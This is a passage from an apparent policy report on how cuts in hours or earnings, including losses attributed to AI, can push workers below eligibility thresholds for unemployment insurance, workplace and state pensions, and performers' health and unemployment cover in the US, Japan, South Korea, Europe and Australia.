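Thresholds also affect how long jobs last. Canada used to require between 10 and 14 weeks of work, with fewer weeks required in regions with high unemployment. In 1990 a delay in Parliament caused the regional variation to lapse, and the minimum rose to 14 weeks everywhere for most of the year. Green and Riddell (1997), in *Qualifying for Unemployment Insurance*, found that many jobs that would have ended after 10 to 13 weeks instead lasted until the worker qualified. Baker and Rea (1998), studying the same episode, found that jobs became more likely to end in the week the worker met the requirement. Rebollo-Sanz (2012) found that dismissals in Spain became more common once workers qualified.

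Employers usually decide when a temporary job ends, so workers could not have produced these patterns alone, and some employers must have been timing the end of jobs to fit the rules. The Canadian evidence is strong because nobody had planned the change around the labour market, but it concerns short and often seasonal jobs. A clerk with ten years at an insurer passed the minimum needed to qualify long ago, and nothing in these studies suggests that an employer would keep that clerk's hours up to protect a future claim.

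### Changing the test

For the $20 worker, a longer base period would help more than a lower minimum. The Economic Policy Institute proposes both. Under its proposal, anyone with 300 hours of work over the last six quarters would qualify if they had worked in at least two of them, and hours from all jobs would count. Someone who worked 15 hours a week for 20 weeks could qualify. States could also base the benefit on the best of the six quarters. The table applies different base periods to the cut from 36 hours to 18 on 1 January 2027.

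| Base period | Last date to claim $360 a week |
|---|---|
| Latest four completed quarters | 31 December 2027 |
| First four of the last five completed quarters | 31 March 2028 |
| Latest six completed quarters | 30 June 2028 |

Six quarters would give the worker three more months than the standard period. That helps if a single cut in hours is followed by a dismissal, but if automation gradually reduces a worker's hours over three or four years, the full-time quarters will fall outside the period under any of these rules.

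States would also need new records for an hours test, since most collect only earnings data from employers. NELP's *Monetary Eligibility Model State Legislation* (2022) includes an hours version and an earnings version. The hours version requires 200 hours of work, or 300 with a six-quarter base period. The earnings version requires $1,450, which is 200 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. A state could adopt the earnings version with the records it already has, and people with higher wages would qualify with fewer hours.

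Senator Wyden proposed another, broader U.S. Senate bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), on 23 October 2026. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents it as preparation for job losses from AI. The bill would set the weekly benefit at no less than 75% of average weekly pay in the highest-earning quarter, up to the state's maximum. It would also guarantee at least 26 weeks of benefits, so a state could no longer pay for fewer weeks because someone's earnings had fallen during the base period.

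Under the 75% rule, the worker would receive $540 a week if dismissed while working 36 hours a week, and $270 if dismissed after a full base period at 18 hours. Both amounts are higher than now, but the cut in hours would still halve the benefit. The bill extends the base period by at least four quarters for people who would otherwise be ineligible because of illness, unpaid leave or reduced pay while caring for someone. The extension does not cover people whose employers cut their hours.

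The bill requires every state to count the latest completed quarter, either for everyone or only for people who don't qualify under the older rule. If a state counted the latest four quarters for everyone, workers with rising earnings would gain, but the $20 worker, whose hours are falling, would lose the full benefit three months sooner. If the state used those quarters only as a fallback, that worker would lose nothing.

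Wyden's 2025 bill, on which the new one builds, would also have stopped states from requiring more than $1,000 of earnings in the highest quarter or $1,500 in the whole base period. At $20 an hour, those limits equal 50 and 75 hours of work, so Arizona would have to accept the worker on 18 hours. Congress would enforce such rules through employers' taxes. The Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment Insurance Improvement Act Section-by-Section Summary*, which describes an earlier Wyden bill, explains that employers in a state that refused to adopt the rules would lose a 5.4% credit against the federal unemployment tax. The tax applies to the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, so they would pay up to $378 more per worker each year.

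The 2026 bill also includes an allowance for jobseekers outside the regular system, such as gig workers, and extra payments for people who retrain after AI displaces them. Singling out AI could cause disputes. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that it would be hard to decide who is eligible for a separate AI unemployment programme. For example, if an insurer loses customers in the year it installs claims software, neither the clerks nor the state can easily prove whether the software or the loss of customers reduced the clerks' hours.

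In the Newsweek article *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, Blake (2026) judged that the bill might have little chance in a Republican-controlled committee. The new Democratic majority should improve its chances there, but Wyden will have to reintroduce it and President Trump could veto it.

### Japan and South Korea

In Japan, a cut in hours can end unemployment cover at once. Employment insurance there generally applies only to people whose contracts provide for at least 20 hours a week, so the $20 worker would lose it on going from 28 hours to 18. A law passed in 2024 will lower the minimum to 10 hours in October 2028, and the worker would then stay insured at both 18 and 15 hours. The government expects the change to extend cover to about 5 million more people. The law also makes it easier for a month of past work to count towards eligibility. A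 month currently counts if the person worked at least 11 days or 80 hours, and from 2028 it will count with 6 days or 40 hours.

South Korea's employment insurance generally excludes people who work less than 60 hours a month in a job, though there are exceptions, such as for people who stay with the employer for at least three months. In July 2025, the government proposed basing coverage on earnings instead of hours and letting people combine their pay from several jobs, so someone with two ten-hour jobs could qualify on the total. The proposal would also calculate the benefit from pay over the year before the job ended rather than the last three months, which would reduce the effect of a recent cut in hours.

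South Korea would be moving from hours to earnings, while Jenkins recommends that American states do the reverse. Both positions are sensible, because earnings are easier to check through tax records and to add up across employers, while hours treat low-paid and high-paid workers equally. The level of the minimum matters more than the unit. An earnings minimum as low as Hawaii's almost eliminates the penalty for low pay, while an hours minimum as high as Washington's can still exclude someone with steady part-time work.

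### Cost, attachment and short jobs

Wider eligibility costs money, but the benefit paid to each new claimant may be small. Someone who worked 300 hours at $7.25 an hour, split evenly between two quarters, would receive about $42 a week if the weekly benefit were 1/26 of highest-quarter pay. The number of new claimants could be large. During the pandemic, the federal government paid benefits to people whom the regular system excluded, and the Economic Policy Institute reports that this group made up 40% of claimants in March 2021, or about 7.5 million people. That figure is a poor guide to normal times because it included many self-employed people whose businesses had closed.

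Longer base periods and higher benefits cost more per claimant, and they can leave people better off out of work. Under Wyden's 75% rule, a worker who had recently dropped from 36 hours to 18 could receive $540 a week after losing a job that paid $360. A benefit one and a half times someone's last pay gives them little reason to accept another part-time job, although supporters could reply that it makes up for both the lost hours and the lost job, and that claimants must look for work. A state could avoid this problem by capping the benefit at recent pay, but this would lower benefits for people who lost most of their hours shortly before dismissal.

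Another objection is that a low minimum lets in people with little attachment to paid work. This is a fair criticism of a $130 threshold, which someone earning $20 an hour can meet in a day, but it is weaker against a requirement to work 300 hours over at least two quarters.

The Canadian studies support a third objection, that employers may create jobs that last just long enough for workers to qualify and let public insurance pay them for the rest of the year. A lower minimum could make such jobs shorter. American employers have less reason to do this because their taxes rise when former workers claim benefits, while Canada charges employers the same rate regardless of how many workers they lay off. The US tax only partly deters them, since states cap the rate and an employer already at the cap pays nothing extra for another layoff.

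## Pension coverage for people whose hours or pay shrink

Unemployment benefits depend on roughly the last year of work, but a pension builds up over a whole career, so short weeks can reduce a person's income decades later. A worker may lose entry to a workplace pension plan, or to the employer's contributions within it. They may stop earning credit toward vesting, which means full ownership of money the employer has already paid in. They may also save less because they earn less. The first two losses happen all at once when hours fall below a threshold. The fall in saving is gradual, but it can cost the worker more than either of the other losses.

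### Joining a US workplace plan

The usual workplace plan in the United States is the 401(k), an investment account into which workers pay part of their wages and many employers add a matching contribution. Employers used to be able to exclude people until they had worked 1,000 hours in a 12-month period, or about 19 hours a week, according to a National Law Review article on how employers count part-time workers' hours. The $20 worker meets this threshold at 28 hours a week (1,456 a year) but not at 18 (936 a year).

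Two laws, the SECURE Acts of 2019 and 2022, made it easier for part-time workers to join workplace retirement plans. Since 2025, employers with a 401(k) plan have had to let people contribute once they have worked at least 500 hours in each of two consecutive years. That is just under 10 hours a week, so someone hired for 15 hours a week would qualify after two years. The rule also covers many 403(b) plans, which schools, hospitals and charities use. It does not cover traditional pensions that pay a set income for life, and union plans for performers often base eligibility on yearly earnings instead of hours.

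The 500-hour route guarantees workers only the chance to save from their own wages. Employers do not have to match their contributions (Stockbridge, 2026, *Long-Term Part-Time Employee Rules*).

People who are already in a plan when their hours fall can usually stay and keep contributing. But some plans pay the employer match only to members who work at least 1,000 hours that year. Under such a plan, the $20 worker would keep the match at 28 hours a week but lose it at 18.

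The loss may be delayed because the test covers a whole year. A worker who puts in four weeks at 36 hours and the rest of the year at 18 still reaches 1,008 hours, enough for that year's match. The loss may also never happen, because an employer can credit 45 hours for each week in which a person works at all, instead of counting actual hours. Someone who works 18 hours every week would then be credited with 2,340 hours a year.

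### Vesting

Workers always own their own contributions to a 401(k). For most employer contributions, a plan can delay ownership until the worker completes three years of service, or phase it in over six. A year normally counts only if the person worked at least 1,000 hours.

Suppose the $20 worker joins an employer in January 2025 at 36 hours a week, and the plan gives full ownership after three years. By the end of 2026 the employer has paid in 3% of wages, or $2,246, and the worker has two years of credit. If hours fall to 18 a week in January 2027, no year at that level counts toward the third, so the worker could stay for another decade and still leave without the $2,246. At 20 hours a week, or 1,040 a year, they would own all of it by the end of 2027.

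People who enter through the 500-hour route vest more easily, because each year with at least 500 hours counts toward vesting. Warner Norcross + Judd's *IRS Publishes Long-Awaited Guidance on Long-Term, Part-Time (LTPT) Employees* (2023) lists these special vesting rules among the topics covered by the IRS's proposed regulations. But the National Law Review's *A Long-Term, Part-Time Employee or Not a Long-Term, Part-Time Employee* explains that a person belongs to this group only if they qualify solely through the 500-hour route. The worker who started at 36 hours qualified under the older test, so the easier rule does not apply to them.

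As a result, a colleague hired at 18 hours a week on the same day in 2025 would have three years of vesting credit by the end of 2027, while the worker whose week had shrunk to 18 hours would still have two. However, the colleague benefits only if the employer chooses to contribute for people on short hours.

### What ten years without a match costs

How much a worker loses without an employer match depends on the employer's formula and on how much the worker saves. Under a common formula, the employer adds 50 cents for each dollar the worker contributes, up to 6% of pay. The table assumes the worker contributes the full 6% at the end of each year, wages keep up with inflation, investments return 4% a year after inflation, and the worker eventually owns the whole match.

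| Situation | Worker's contribution a year | Match a year | Balance after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours a week, with match | $2,246 | $1,123 | $40,460 |
| 18 hours a week, with match | $1,123 | $562 | $20,230 |
| 18 hours a week, no match | $1,123 | $0 | $13,490 |

If the worker's hours fall from 36 to 18 and the employer match ends, the worker has $26,970 less in retirement savings after ten years. Lower pay accounts for three quarters of that gap, and the missing match accounts for the remaining $6,740. If the employer had matched every dollar up to 6% of pay, the loss from the missing match would be twice as large. A worker who was not contributing would lose no retirement savings, and many people earning $18,720 a year could not afford to contribute 6%.

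Under the 2022 law, a federal Saver's Match is due to replace the Saver's Credit from the 2027 tax year. A single person earning $18,720 who saved 6% of pay would get $562, the same amount as the missing employer match. They would get it with or without an employer contribution, so it would soften the loss of the employer match but not remove the sudden drop when that match ends.

This cliff is much smaller than the one in health insurance, where the average employer contribution for one person is $8,132 a year, more than 14 times the $562 match. An employer has little reason to change anyone's hours to save $562, and one that wants to spend less on pensions can usually reduce the match for everyone.

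### Social Security

Social Security, the federal programme of retirement and disability pensions, has a low earnings threshold. People qualify for a retirement pension with 40 credits, normally earned over at least ten years. In 2027 each $1,970 of earnings will bring one credit, up to four a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*, a guide to how the programme calculates benefits. Four credits will require $7,880, which the worker paid $20 an hour would earn in 394 hours, or less than 8 hours a week. At 15 hours a week, the worker would earn almost twice that amount. Earnings from all employers count together, whenever in the year the person earns them.

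The size of a Social Security pension depends on average earnings. The Social Security Administration adjusts past earnings for wage growth, takes the highest 35 years and works out a monthly average. For people who become eligible in 2026, the formula has thresholds at $1,286 and $7,749 a month (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The pension is 90% of the average up to the first threshold, plus 32% of the part between the two and 15% of anything above. Because each rate applies only to the part of the average within its band, a small fall in earnings causes only a small fall in the pension.

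The table applies the 2026 formula to three careers at $20 an hour in today's wages, with the pension starting at full retirement age.

| Career | Average monthly earnings | Monthly pension |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years at 36 hours a week | $3,120 | $1,744 |
| 25 years at 36 hours, then 10 at 18 | $2,674 | $1,602 |
| 35 years at 18 hours a week | $1,560 | $1,245 |

Ten years at half pay reduce the pension by about 8%. For someone who works 40 years in all, the calculation excludes the five lowest-paid years, so the first five years on short hours would not reduce the pension.

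In dollars, though, this gradual reduction is larger than the loss from the missing match. It comes to about $1,700 a year for life, while a worker who drew 4% a year from the missing $6,740 would get about $270.

Disability insurance has a stricter test because it also requires recent work. People aged 31 or over generally need 20 credits from the ten years before they became disabled. Steady part-time work is enough, since two credits a year require only $3,940 in earnings at the 2027 rate, or about four hours a week at $20 an hour. But coverage lapses after a long gap in work. Someone who stops at the end of 2026 after decades of full-time work would lose disability coverage at the end of 2031. If they became disabled in 2032, they would get no disability pension, though they would still qualify for a retirement pension.

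### Earnings thresholds in Britain and Switzerland

British employers must automatically enrol workers in a pension if they are between 22 and state pension age and earn more than £10,000 a year in that job. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Review of the Automatic Enrolment Earnings Trigger and Qualifying Earnings Band* (2025) kept this threshold for 2026/27. At the April 2026 minimum wage of £12.71 an hour, a person working 15 hours a week earns about £9,910 a year, just under the threshold. The threshold applies to each job separately, so someone with two such jobs may have no pension from either.

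Workers lose little at the £10,000 threshold because those who earn between £6,240 and £10,000 can ask to join their employer's pension scheme. The employer must then contribute at least 3% of their earnings above £6,240, or about £113 a year for someone on £10,000. Workers whose pay falls below £10,000 after they have joined normally stay in the scheme, and the employer keeps contributing while they earn more than £6,240. Short hours therefore affect existing members less than people who start a new job on the same hours, who have to ask to join.

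The £10,000 trigger has not changed since 2014, so rising wages keep bringing more people into automatic enrolment. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that the latest freeze will add about 39,000 private-sector savers, for a total of 16.9 million. It froze the trigger mainly to provide stability while a Pensions Commission reviews the whole system. It does not estimate how many people the trigger excludes.

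Switzerland's threshold is higher, and people below it have fewer rights. Employees must belong to an occupational pension scheme if they earn more than CHF 22,680 a year from one employer. In 2023 about 657,000 employees, 414,000 of them women, earned less than the threshold in their main job, according to the Swiss Federal Council's report on people with several jobs, *Situation der Mehrfachbeschäftigten in der zweiten Säule verbessern* (2025). Cover is compulsory for someone who earns CHF 60,000 from one job but not for someone who earns it from three jobs that pay CHF 20,000 each. The scheme also insures members against disability and death, so people below the threshold miss out on that insurance as well as retirement savings.

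Workers in Switzerland can lose compulsory occupational pension cover without a pay cut if the earnings threshold rises. The law sets the threshold at three quarters of the maximum state pension, which will rise from CHF 2,520 to CHF 2,560 a month in January 2027 (Südostschweiz, *Minimale AHV-Rente steigt um 20 Franken*, 2026). That implies a new threshold of CHF 23,040 a year. Someone who still earned CHF 22,900 a year would then drop out of the compulsory scheme.

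Workers who stay well above the threshold can lose more in pension contributions than those who fall just below it, because contributions apply only to pay above a fixed deduction of CHF 26,460, with a minimum insured amount of CHF 3,780. If a worker's pay fell from CHF 60,000 to CHF 40,000, a 33% cut, their insured pay would fall from CHF 33,540 to CHF 13,540, reducing pension contributions by 60%. The change at the threshold itself is small. For a 50-year-old, total contributions there are 15% of CHF 3,780, or CHF 567 a year, and the employer must pay at least half.

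Swiss tax records suggest that few people adjust their pay to stay on one side of the threshold for compulsory pension saving. *Behavioral Responses to a Pension Savings Mandate* (Burgherr, 2022) compared people in the canton of Bern who earned slightly more than the threshold with people who earned slightly less, and found that such adjustments were unlikely to have distorted the results. For each extra percentage point of pay that went into compulsory saving, people also put 0.3 to 0.4 points more into private pension accounts. They apparently took the money from their other savings, so their total saving did not clearly change, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

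Swiss voters have twice rejected reforms that would have helped part-time workers. The most recent, set out in the legal text *Reform der beruflichen Vorsorge* (Bundesblatt, 2023), would have lowered the threshold to CHF 19,845 and replaced the fixed deduction with a rule insuring 80% of pay. The government expected it to give about 100,000 employees new or better cover. In September 2024, 67% of voters rejected it, but the package also reduced the rate at which funds convert savings into pensions, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the threshold.

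### Japan's limits for employees and dependants

In Japan, a cut in hours can end a person's own pension cover and make them eligible for free cover through a spouse. Part-time employees generally join the employees' pension and health insurance schemes if they work at least 20 hours a week in a firm with more than 50 employees. Someone whose hours fell from 28 a week to 18 would leave both schemes. A single person would then have to pay flat-rate pension contributions without an employer's share, and would stop building up an earnings-related pension. A person married to an insured employee could instead become a dependant if their expected income was below ¥1.3 million a year, and would get health cover and a basic pension without paying contributions.

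Because the ¥1.3 million limit is a maximum, it gives married people, mostly women, a reason to work less. The law firm One Asia Lawyers lists workers limiting their hours among the reasons for Japan's recent pension reform. HR Policy Global's *Japan Legislates Social Welfare Overhaul* says businesses blame the rules for limiting the supply of female labour. Neither source measures the size of the problem.

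Japan is removing some of the limits in stages. The government scheduled an end in October 2026 to the rule that part-time employees must also earn at least ¥88,000 a month, or about ¥1.06 million a year. The rule had become redundant because anyone who works 20 hours a week at ¥1,016 an hour earns that much, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare notes that the minimum wage is at least ¥1,016 in every prefecture. Firms with 36 to 50 employees will come under the 20-hour rule in October 2027, and the smallest in October 2035. The Japan Times (2024) reported that concern about costs for small businesses had delayed a decision on these dates.

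The 20-hour minimum will remain, so the end of the pay test matters less for people facing a cut in hours. A worker who drops to 18 hours a week still falls outside the employees' schemes, whatever they earn. The ¥1.3 million limit for dependants will also remain. Since April 2026, insurers have judged a dependant's income by the pay expected under the employment contract, according to Washinmura's *The 1.3 Million Yen Wall Era* (2026). This should make unplanned overtime less likely to end a spouse's free cover.

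### Australia's abolition of its threshold

Australia abolished its minimum earnings threshold for employer retirement contributions from 1 July 2022. From 1992 until then, employers had to contribute to a worker's retirement account only for months in which they paid that worker at least A$450. Clayton Utz's *Employers beware* explains that people with uneven pay received contributions only for the months in which they reached the threshold. Someone who earned A$440 a month from each of three employers received none. Some other exclusions remain, such as one for part-time employees under 18.

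According to CareSuper's *Low-income earners to get a super boost*, the government's Retirement Income Review found that the threshold affected about 197,000 women and 114,000 men. Bragg (2023) reported that the pension fund Rest later estimated that as many as 260,000 of its own members had benefited in the first year. For a single fund, that is surprisingly close to the national total of about 311,000. Rest may have counted everyone who earned less than $450 in even one month, which would include many people who usually earned more. Neither figure shows whether employers had kept anyone's pay down to avoid contributing.

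At the current contribution rate of 12%, a person earning $450 a month gets $54 a month in contributions, or $648 a year. The threshold for contributions was originally meant to spare employers paperwork, but MLC's *Changes to super guarantee from 1 July 2022* notes that digital payroll reporting had made it unnecessary.

### The case for leaving small jobs out

Even with cheaper paperwork, there are still arguments for a threshold. Small accounts can cost a lot to run relative to their contributions. The Swiss Federal Council warns that abolishing the Swiss threshold would bring in high-turnover holiday and casual jobs, and that funds would pass the extra costs on to employers and members. If the fixed deduction stayed in place, the new members would also save very little. In Australia, the Association of Superannuation Funds of Australia's *Justice for low income earners* argued that laws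 protecting small balances had removed nearly all the objections to ending the $450 test. The association represents funds that gain from more contributions, but a cap on fees for small accounts does address the concern that charges would consume them.

Employers would also pay more. In Switzerland, a household that employs a cleaner for a few hours a week might have to join a pension fund, and could struggle to find one that would accept it. Restaurants, hotels and construction firms would be among the most affected.

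An hours threshold would not solve these problems. The Swiss Federal Council considered linking parts of the scheme to the percentage of a full-time job a person works, but found that Switzerland has no standard definition of full-time work and that pension funds cannot check hours. Pay is easier to verify, but a pay test is harder on low-paid workers, as it is in unemployment insurance.

Low earners may also need the cash now. For the worker earning $20 an hour for 18 hours a week, a 6% contribution takes $94 a month out of gross pay of $1,560. If that worker had spent 25 years at 36 hours and then ten at 18, Social Security would pay $1,602 a month, slightly more than the job did, so saving more for retirement would not be an obvious priority. Burgherr found that people with low household incomes reduced their private pension saving when the compulsory scheme covered more of their pay,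 which suggests that some of them could not afford both.

This is a good reason to let low earners decline to contribute, as Germany does for people in small jobs. It is a weaker reason to excuse employers from contributing, because a worker who loses an employer's contribution gets no extra cash unless wages rise to replace it. A right to opt in may not help many people. Swiss workers whose separate jobs each pay less than the threshold can ask for cover if their combined pay is high enough, and their employers must then pay half the contributions. But few pension funds offer this cover, and only 284 people had signed up at the one fund legally required to accept them.

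## Freelancers and performers whose coverage depends on yearly earnings

Actors and illustrators who work from job to job can lose coverage without an employer dismissing them or cutting their weekly hours. If AI takes over some of their jobs, their earnings or hours for the year may fall below the minimum for health or unemployment cover. That minimum is high in the main health plan for American performers, lower in France's unemployment insurance for performers, and very low in Germany's insurance fund for artists. No study has yet linked AI to lost eligibility in any of the three.

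### The American performers' health plan

SAG-AFTRA, the union for American film, television and radio performers, has a health plan for members who work enough over four calendar quarters. The plan's *SAG-AFTRA Health Benefits* gives the minimum earnings as $28,090 for coverage starting in 2026 and $28,933 for coverage starting in 2027. Only pay on which an employer must contribute to the plan counts, including residuals, which are paid to performers when a production is shown again.

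Members can also qualify with 108 days of work, which the plan calculates by dividing a member's pay for performing, without residuals, by the union's minimum daily rate. At $268 a day, 108 days come to $28,944, which already meets the earnings minimum for 2027, so the days test matters mainly to people on contracts with lower daily rates. Hudson (2026), in *Hollywood Actors Losing Health Insurance Make Desperate Public Pleas*, gives minimum rates of $256 a day for low-budget productions and $1,283 for productions with budgets of at least $2 million. At the higher rate, 23 days of work are enough to qualify on earnings.

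A voice actor who does 28 jobs a year at $1,040 each earns $29,120. This is the same as the $20-an-hour worker earns at 28 hours a week, and $187 more than the plan requires for 2027. If a producer uses AI for one of those jobs, the actor earns $28,080 and no longer qualifies. The actor could also lose coverage without losing any work, because the minimum rises by 3% a year.

| Year coverage starts | Minimum earnings | Position of an actor earning $29,120 |
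|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $28,090 | $1,030 above |
| 2027 | $28,933 | $187 above |
| 2028 | $29,801 | $681 below |
| 2029 | $30,695 | $1,575 below |
| 2030 | $31,616 | $2,496 below |

Minimum pay for screen work also rises by 3% a year under the union's 2026 agreement with the studios, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. A performer on minimum rates who works the same number of days should therefore keep up. Performers paid above the minimum aren't guaranteed the same raise, and competition from AI could hold down their fees.

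Coverage ends some time after earnings fall, because the plan provides it 12 months at a time. Coverage for a calendar year depends on earnings in the 12 months ending the previous September. If the voice actor's work stops on 1 October 2026, the plan still covers them until the end of 2027.

The cost of losing coverage depends on the performer's other income. In 2027 the SAG-AFTRA Health Plan will charge a single member $390 a quarter, or $1,560 a year, according to its *Changes to Minimum Earnings Requirements and Premiums*. Someone who lives alone on $28,000 from acting would pay about the same for a subsidised marketplace plan, though it might cover less. If they also earned $40,000 from other freelance work, their total income would be too high for the premium tax credit, and they would pay the full price of an $8,000 plan. That $40,000 would not count toward the union plan's earnings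 minimum.

Some long-standing members can keep their coverage at a reduced rate for another 12 or 18 months if they earned at least $22,300, the figure for 2027. The actor Jack Haven was about $4,000 short of the full minimum in September 2026, according to *'I Saw the TV Glow' Star Jack Haven Says They Need $4,000* (Lennon, 2026). Haven would meet the $22,300 test but would also need enough credits from past years. Drake Bell would not meet the earnings test, despite 35 years of acting. *Drake Bell Blasts SAG-AFTRA Over Denied Health Coverage* (Ocho, 2026) reports that he had $17,480.53 in qualifying earnings.

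### Why few American performers qualify

*SAG-AFTRA Launches Universal Healthcare Group to Lobby for Affordable Member Plans* (Patton, 2026) quotes Sean Astin, the union's president, as saying in November 2026 that "a substantial majority of our members do not qualify". Hudson cites a Variety figure of about 90% of actors without coverage from the plan. In 2020 the plan had 33,000 participants, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2020), when the union had about 160,000 members, so participants equalled about 21% of membership. This percentage may not be comparable with the Variety figure for actors, because the union also represents journalists and singers, so the two figures do not show that the share with coverage has halved.

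Changes to the plan account for some of the losses. It used to offer basic coverage to members who earned at least $18,040 and better coverage to those who earned at least $35,020. In 2020 the plan announced a single minimum of $25,950, according to News Sniffer's *SAG-AFTRA Members Complain of Changes in Health Insurance* (2020). A member whose earnings fell from $36,000 to $25,000 would have moved to the basic plan under the old rules but would lose coverage under the new ones. The union expected 3,300 members to lose eligibility.

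Performers also have less work. AV Club's *SAG-AFTRA's health insurance situation so rough now that it's just praying for* (2026) attributes this to a general slowdown, with fewer productions around Los Angeles and shorter shoots. AI may also be reducing work, but nobody has separated its effect from the slowdown's.

### France's 507 hours and the dubbing industry

French performers and technicians who work on short contracts can claim unemployment benefits between jobs if they have worked 507 hours in 12 months. Each flat fee a performer receives for an engagement counts as 12 hours. An actor paid only in flat fees needs 43 of them to qualify, because 42 add up to 504 hours.

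SUD Culture, a union that opposes the change, says in *Intermittence pour toustes !* (2026) that the employers' federation MEDEF wants to raise the minimum to 557 hours. An actor would then need 47 fees to qualify. Many people are already well short of the current minimum. France Travail's *L'emploi intermittent dans le spectacle au cours de l'année 2024* (2025) counts 305,000 people and 129 million hours of work, an average of 423 hours each. But a third of them had only one or two contracts in the year, so regular performers work more than the average.

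Dubbing is especially exposed to AI because software can now produce a film's dialogue in another language without recording an actor. In March 2025 Amazon announced that it would use AI to dub several films and series, as the French deputy Alexis Corbière noted in a parliamentary question, *Utilisation de l'IA pour les doublages*. This takes work from actors only if Amazon would otherwise have paid them to dub those titles.

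The number of people employed in dubbing on short contracts fell by 5%, from 7,397 in 2023 (Les Voix, 2024) to 7,006 in 2024 (Les Voix, 2025), according to payroll data reported by the voice actors' association Les Voix. The number of permanent staff fell by 6%, from 3,116 to 2,928. AI may have contributed, but the Hollywood strikes of 2023 may also have left fewer American productions to dub. These figures are also headcounts, so they don't measure the hours each person worked, which determine eligibility.

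The much larger figures in the French debate are warnings. Les Voix cites a study that counted more than 15,000 jobs under threat in the Paris region, and a question in the Assemblée nationale repeats the number, adding that about 5,000 of them are performers' jobs. But dubbing employed only 9,934 people in 2024, so the 15,000 looks more like a count of everyone who depends on the industry than a forecast of job losses. In February 2026, about 4,000 actors backed Adami's open letter *IA : 4000 comédiennes et comédiens tirent la sonnette d'alarme* (2026), which calls for urgent protection from AI. The letter shows how worried actors are but doesn't measure how much work they have lost.

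Available hours are also falling for other reasons. *Lettre ouverte au Premier ministre*, from the stage directors' union SNMS, describes a sector that stops hiring and interrupts projects more often than it dismisses people. The letter is about public funding, but AI could reduce performers' hours in the same way.

### Germany's low minimum

Germany's artists' social insurance fund, the Künstlersozialkasse, gives self-employed artists and writers access to public health, long-term care and pension insurance. Members pay about half the cost. Companies that use their work pay about 30% through a levy, and the federal government pays the other 20%, according to the fund's *Künstlersozialversicherung*. For a member with an income of €12,000, the fund pays about €184 a month toward contributions, or roughly €2,200 a year.

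To stay insured, members must earn more than €3,900 a year from self-employed artistic or journalistic work, after expenses. They can fall short in two years out of six without losing coverage, and newcomers have no minimum for their first three years. Members expected to earn an average of €21,016 in 2025, so the average member would have to lose 81% of that to fall to the minimum. Even women in music, the lowest-paid group, would have to lose 72% of their average €14,143.

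Members who also do self-employed work that is not artistic face a second test, which is easier to fail. Their artistic work must bring in more than the other work. Tempel (2026), the head of the fund, explains this rule in *Soziale Lage von Künstlerinnen und Künstlern*, a statement to parliament. Suppose an illustrator earns €12,000 from illustration and €8,000 from a cleaning business, then loses €5,000 of the illustration income to AI. The remaining €7,000 is still well above the €3,900 threshold, but it is less than the cleaning income, so the illustrator could lose their insurance. Taking on more cleaning to replace the lost income would widen the gap. Tempel cites a study of people working in culture and the creative industries, in which more than 60% of respondents had more than one occupation.

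The fund's membership fell from 193,651 in 2022 to 186,592 in 2025, according to *Soziale Lage von Künstlerinnen und Künstlern*, Zimmermann's (2026) statement for the German Cultural Council. In the group that includes authors, journalists and translators, membership fell by 14% between 2015 and 2025. Most of that decade came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain the whole decline. Membership among performing artists rose by 32% over the same period.

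Income data are no clearer. Mangold (2026) of the union ver.di pointed out at the same hearing that the fund's figures are members' own forecasts for the coming year. A sudden loss of commissions would therefore not show up immediately. The published averages also combine translators with other writers, which could hide a fall in translation fees.

Zimmermann reports that self-employed artists are losing many "bread-and-butter jobs" to AI, meaning the routine commissions that often provide their basic income and pay for more ambitious projects. This is an early finding from the Cultural Council's working groups, and Zimmermann says nobody can yet put an exact number on the losses. If the finding is right, artists are losing the work that did most to keep their incomes steady.

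AI could also weaken the fund's finances. The levy is a percentage of the fees that companies pay to freelancers, so a publisher that replaces an illustrator with software pays no levy on that work.

### Making producers contribute for AI performers

SAG-AFTRA has tried to address the same problem through its contracts. The contracts distinguish between a digital replica, which imitates a particular performer, and a synthetic performer, which is AI-generated and does not represent a real person. Under the union's 2025 contract for advertisements, a performer whose replica appears must receive the fees they would have earned in person, according to DLA Piper (2025).

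Under a SAG-AFTRA contract, if an advertisement uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human in a main on-camera role, the producer must pay one and a half session fees for the synthetic performer, plus pension and health contributions on that amount. The contract also raised the total contribution rate from 20.5% to 23.5%, according to the union. If the session fee is $1,000, the producer would pay $1,500 plus $352.50 in contributions for the synthetic performer. A human performer would cost $1,000 plus $235 in contributions, before any fees for showing the advertisement. The union said it wanted to remove the economic advantage of using synthetic performers.

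The agreements for film and television rely more on restrictions. The 2023 agreement required producers to get a performer's consent for a digital replica, and to notify the union and offer to bargain before using a synthetic performer. Under the 2026 agreement, producers can use a synthetic performer only if it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They also need a business reason to scan someone for a replica, and cannot use replicas to replace performers during a strike. In a dispute over a synthetic performer, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human performer would have earned, according to Particle News' *SAG-AFTRA Ratifies Four-Year Deal Locking In AI Limits and Pension Merger*. The union expects the rules to limit synthetic performers to a few cases.

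The 2026 agreement also raises studios' health contributions by 1% and includes a plan to merge the union's two pension plans. Screen Daily notes that performers' earnings will then no longer be split between the two.

None of this necessarily helps a particular performer reach the health plan's minimum. The plan counts wages that a member earned and on which the employer had to contribute. Pay for the use of someone's replica should meet that definition if contributions are due on it. A contribution for a synthetic performer does not, because no member earned the wage. The money goes to the fund, and the actor who might have had the role gets no credit. The plan's trustees could lower the minimum if the fund had more money, but in August 2026, weeks after the studios began contributing more, they confirmed the increases in the minimum through 2030.

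Producers could object that these contributions make them pay for the health insurance of people they did not hire. The charge would also be hard to justify where a producer would never have hired a human, for example to fill the back of a crowd scene. And because it applies only to employers with a union contract, it could give an advantage to those without one. These objections are reasonable against a charge on every use of AI, but weaker where a synthetic performer takes a role that a producer would otherwise have given to a human.

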